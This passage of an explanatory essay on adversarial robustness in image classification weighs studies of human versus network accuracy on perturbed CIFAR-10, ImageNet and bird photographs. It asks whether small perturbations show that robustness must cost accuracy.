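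A more basic limit is that AutoAttack targeted the network. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures measure only how far the correct class remains visible in images designed to fool the network, not how people would perform against an attack aimed at them. Such an attack could be at least as effective, since it could use the same images. The 90.46% is therefore an upper bound on the average person's robust accuracy, and the generous credit makes the bound looser.

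GPT-4's score shows how loose such a bound can be. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that 85.31% doesn't make GPT-4 more robust than their own network, because nobody had computed the perturbations against GPT-4. Likewise, people's 90.46% and the network's 73.71% don't establish that people are more robust, because the images include every one on which the network failed, but nobody chose any because people would fail on them. People may well be far more robust, but the comparison by Gaziv and colleagues, in which neither side was the target, is better evidence for that.

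Even as an upper bound, the figure shows that people, under the usual scoring, do not give the right label under every change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On roughly one image in sixteen, AutoAttack led people to give a wrong answer where they would have given the right one, even though it was designed to fool networks. The students' vote therefore can't show that a classifier could resist every such change while losing at most 4.3 points of accuracy. At best, it shows how much a classifier would lose if it matched the vote's own robust accuracy, which nobody has measured.

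### Changes that alter the picture

Other researchers have also found small perturbations that change what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways a classifier can fail on an altered image. It can change its answer when the true class is the same, which is the failure that robust accuracy measures, or it can keep its answer when the true class has changed. They produced failures of the second kind with perturbations so small that the networks were provably robust to them, though human labellers said the class had changed.

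Robust accuracy counts a classifier as correct when it keeps its original answer on a slightly altered image, even if the alteration has changed what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show that defences against the opposite error, where the answer changes but the object does not, make this one more common. They trace this to features in standard datasets that are too robust. Suppose every deer in a dataset stood in a forest and every horse in a field. A classifier that used only the background would be accurate and very hard to attack, but it would still label the image "deer" after someone redrew the animal as a horse. This conflict between two kinds of error on altered images does not by itself lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

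Some of the accuracy that robust networks lose may come from training on images that no longer match their labels. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step attack that they use in training to a horse photograph, the result looked to people like a dog, or like something between a dog and a horse. Adversarial training would teach the network to label this picture a horse, which might make it more likely to mistake real dogs for horses. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training but don't measure how much accuracy that would recover.

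*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two more examples at 8/255. Fort attacked a network that combines its predictions from many layers and image resolutions, making it call a house a road and the sea a mountain. In November 2024 he showed the two pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of labels, and most people made the same mistakes as the network. This evidence is anecdotal, because Fort chose both pictures himself, gives no head count, and helped the audience towards the wrong answer by including it on the list. He does say that successful attacks on this network affected people in this way "not infrequently".

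Most of Fort's note is about a different team's attack on the same defence. That team's program ran up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. A picture altered by 83/255 was visibly distorted. The same mistake in an experiment on people would make them look much more fragile at 8/255 than they are.

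### Changes that people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested something close to Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption that people can't perceive small ℓ∞ changes. They asked 330 people online whether photographs of birds, 224 pixels wide, had been altered. Each person saw the originals of ten photographs and four attacked copies of each, in which pixel values could change by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255.

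People noticed the change more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and more than half the time at 4/255. They almost always missed the smallest changes. The participants had learned from examples what to look for, and they could compare versions of the same photograph from memory. Someone who came across one altered picture in daily life would probably notice less.

People can see that a photograph is grainy and still recognise a robin, just as they recognised the omelettes at 16/255. The survey matters for much smaller changes. If people can't tell an altered picture from the original, the alteration can hardly change what they call it, apart from slight biases like the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured at 2/255. The robustness premise is therefore quite safe at 1/255 for photographs of this size. Ordinary networks already fail almost completely at that budget. One with 73.72% standard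 accuracy on these bird photographs had 0.15% robust accuracy.

The argument from human vision assumes that people are accurate, but most people couldn't name anything close to the 200 bird species in this collection, and the survey didn't ask them to. The most accurate robust network that Redgrave and Czajka trained classified 63.32% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.88% for an ordinary network of the same design. An experienced birdwatcher might be both accurate and robust here, which would make bird species a better test of the argument than CIFAR-10, but none of these experiments tested birdwatchers.

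### Invalid images and the distance between classes

The deceptive images seem to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 56 steps from any training image with a different label. Each deceptive image lies within 8 steps of a test image, yet looks to most people like something else.

Suppose an attack has turned a horse photograph into a picture that people call a dog. If the class "dog" contains every picture that people would call a dog, the horse and dog classes are at most 8/255 apart, so r is at most 4/255 instead of the measured 27/255 or 28/255. The separation theorem then does not cover a budget of 8/255. Any classifier that agrees with people about both pictures fails the robust test on the horse. With about 280 deceptive images among 10,000, such a classifier could have at most about 97.2% robust accuracy. The limit is probably lower, because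 AutoAttack does not search for pictures that deceive people.

On this reading, the invalid images refute separation but don't yet establish a tradeoff. A classifier that labels the photograph "horse" and the altered copy "dog" loses robust accuracy but no standard accuracy. There would be a tradeoff only if pictures like the altered copy also occurred as ordinary photographs labelled "dog", because a classifier could not then be both right about the dog and robust on the horse. If such dogs were as common as the horses next to them, a robust classifier would get one photograph in each pair wrong. Since 2.8% of test images have a known deceptive neighbour, standard accuracy would then fall by about 1.4 percentage points.

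The other reading is that deceptive images lie outside the natural distribution and so belong to no class. Elsayed and colleagues remark that an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and that it is philosophically difficult to say what its true class is. Yang and colleagues defined separation for images that actually occur. If no camera ever produces the dog-like picture, it does not change the distance between real horses and real dogs, and a classifier can call it a horse without misclassifying any photograph.

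The rule that Yang and colleagues used in their proof, which picks the class with the nearest known image, would answer "horse". The dog-like picture is at most 8 steps from a horse photograph and at least 48 steps from any training image with a different label. But people answer "dog". On this reading an accurate and robust classifier may well exist, but human vision isn't one, at least at 8/255. An argument that appeals to both human vision and the separation of photographs therefore relies on two classifiers that disagree about these images.

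The result is similar for larger photographs. Gaziv and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance. A classifier that changed its answer only halfway between two such photographs would withstand a change of 65, but a change of 30 is enough to alter most people's answers. People's class boundaries are therefore much closer to the photographs than the distances between photographs require.

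It is hard to say which reading is right. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured show that real photographs are usually far from each other, so the distance of 48 steps doesn't show that the dog-like picture is unlike any real dog. A new photograph of a dog could easily be as isolated as the altered picture. Random noise almost never turns a horse into a dog, but this shows only that dog-like pictures are rare among the neighbours of a horse photograph, not that they are rare among photographs of dogs.

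A better test would estimate how likely a camera is to produce each deceptive image. The image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used to make training data model how CIFAR-10 photographs are distributed, so one could compare the probability such a generator assigns to a deceptive "dog" with the probability it assigns to real dogs. If the two were similar, the first reading would be right for those images, and robustness would require giving up some accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If the deceptive images were far less probable, they would lower people's robust accuracy without showing that anyone has to give up accuracy on photographs.
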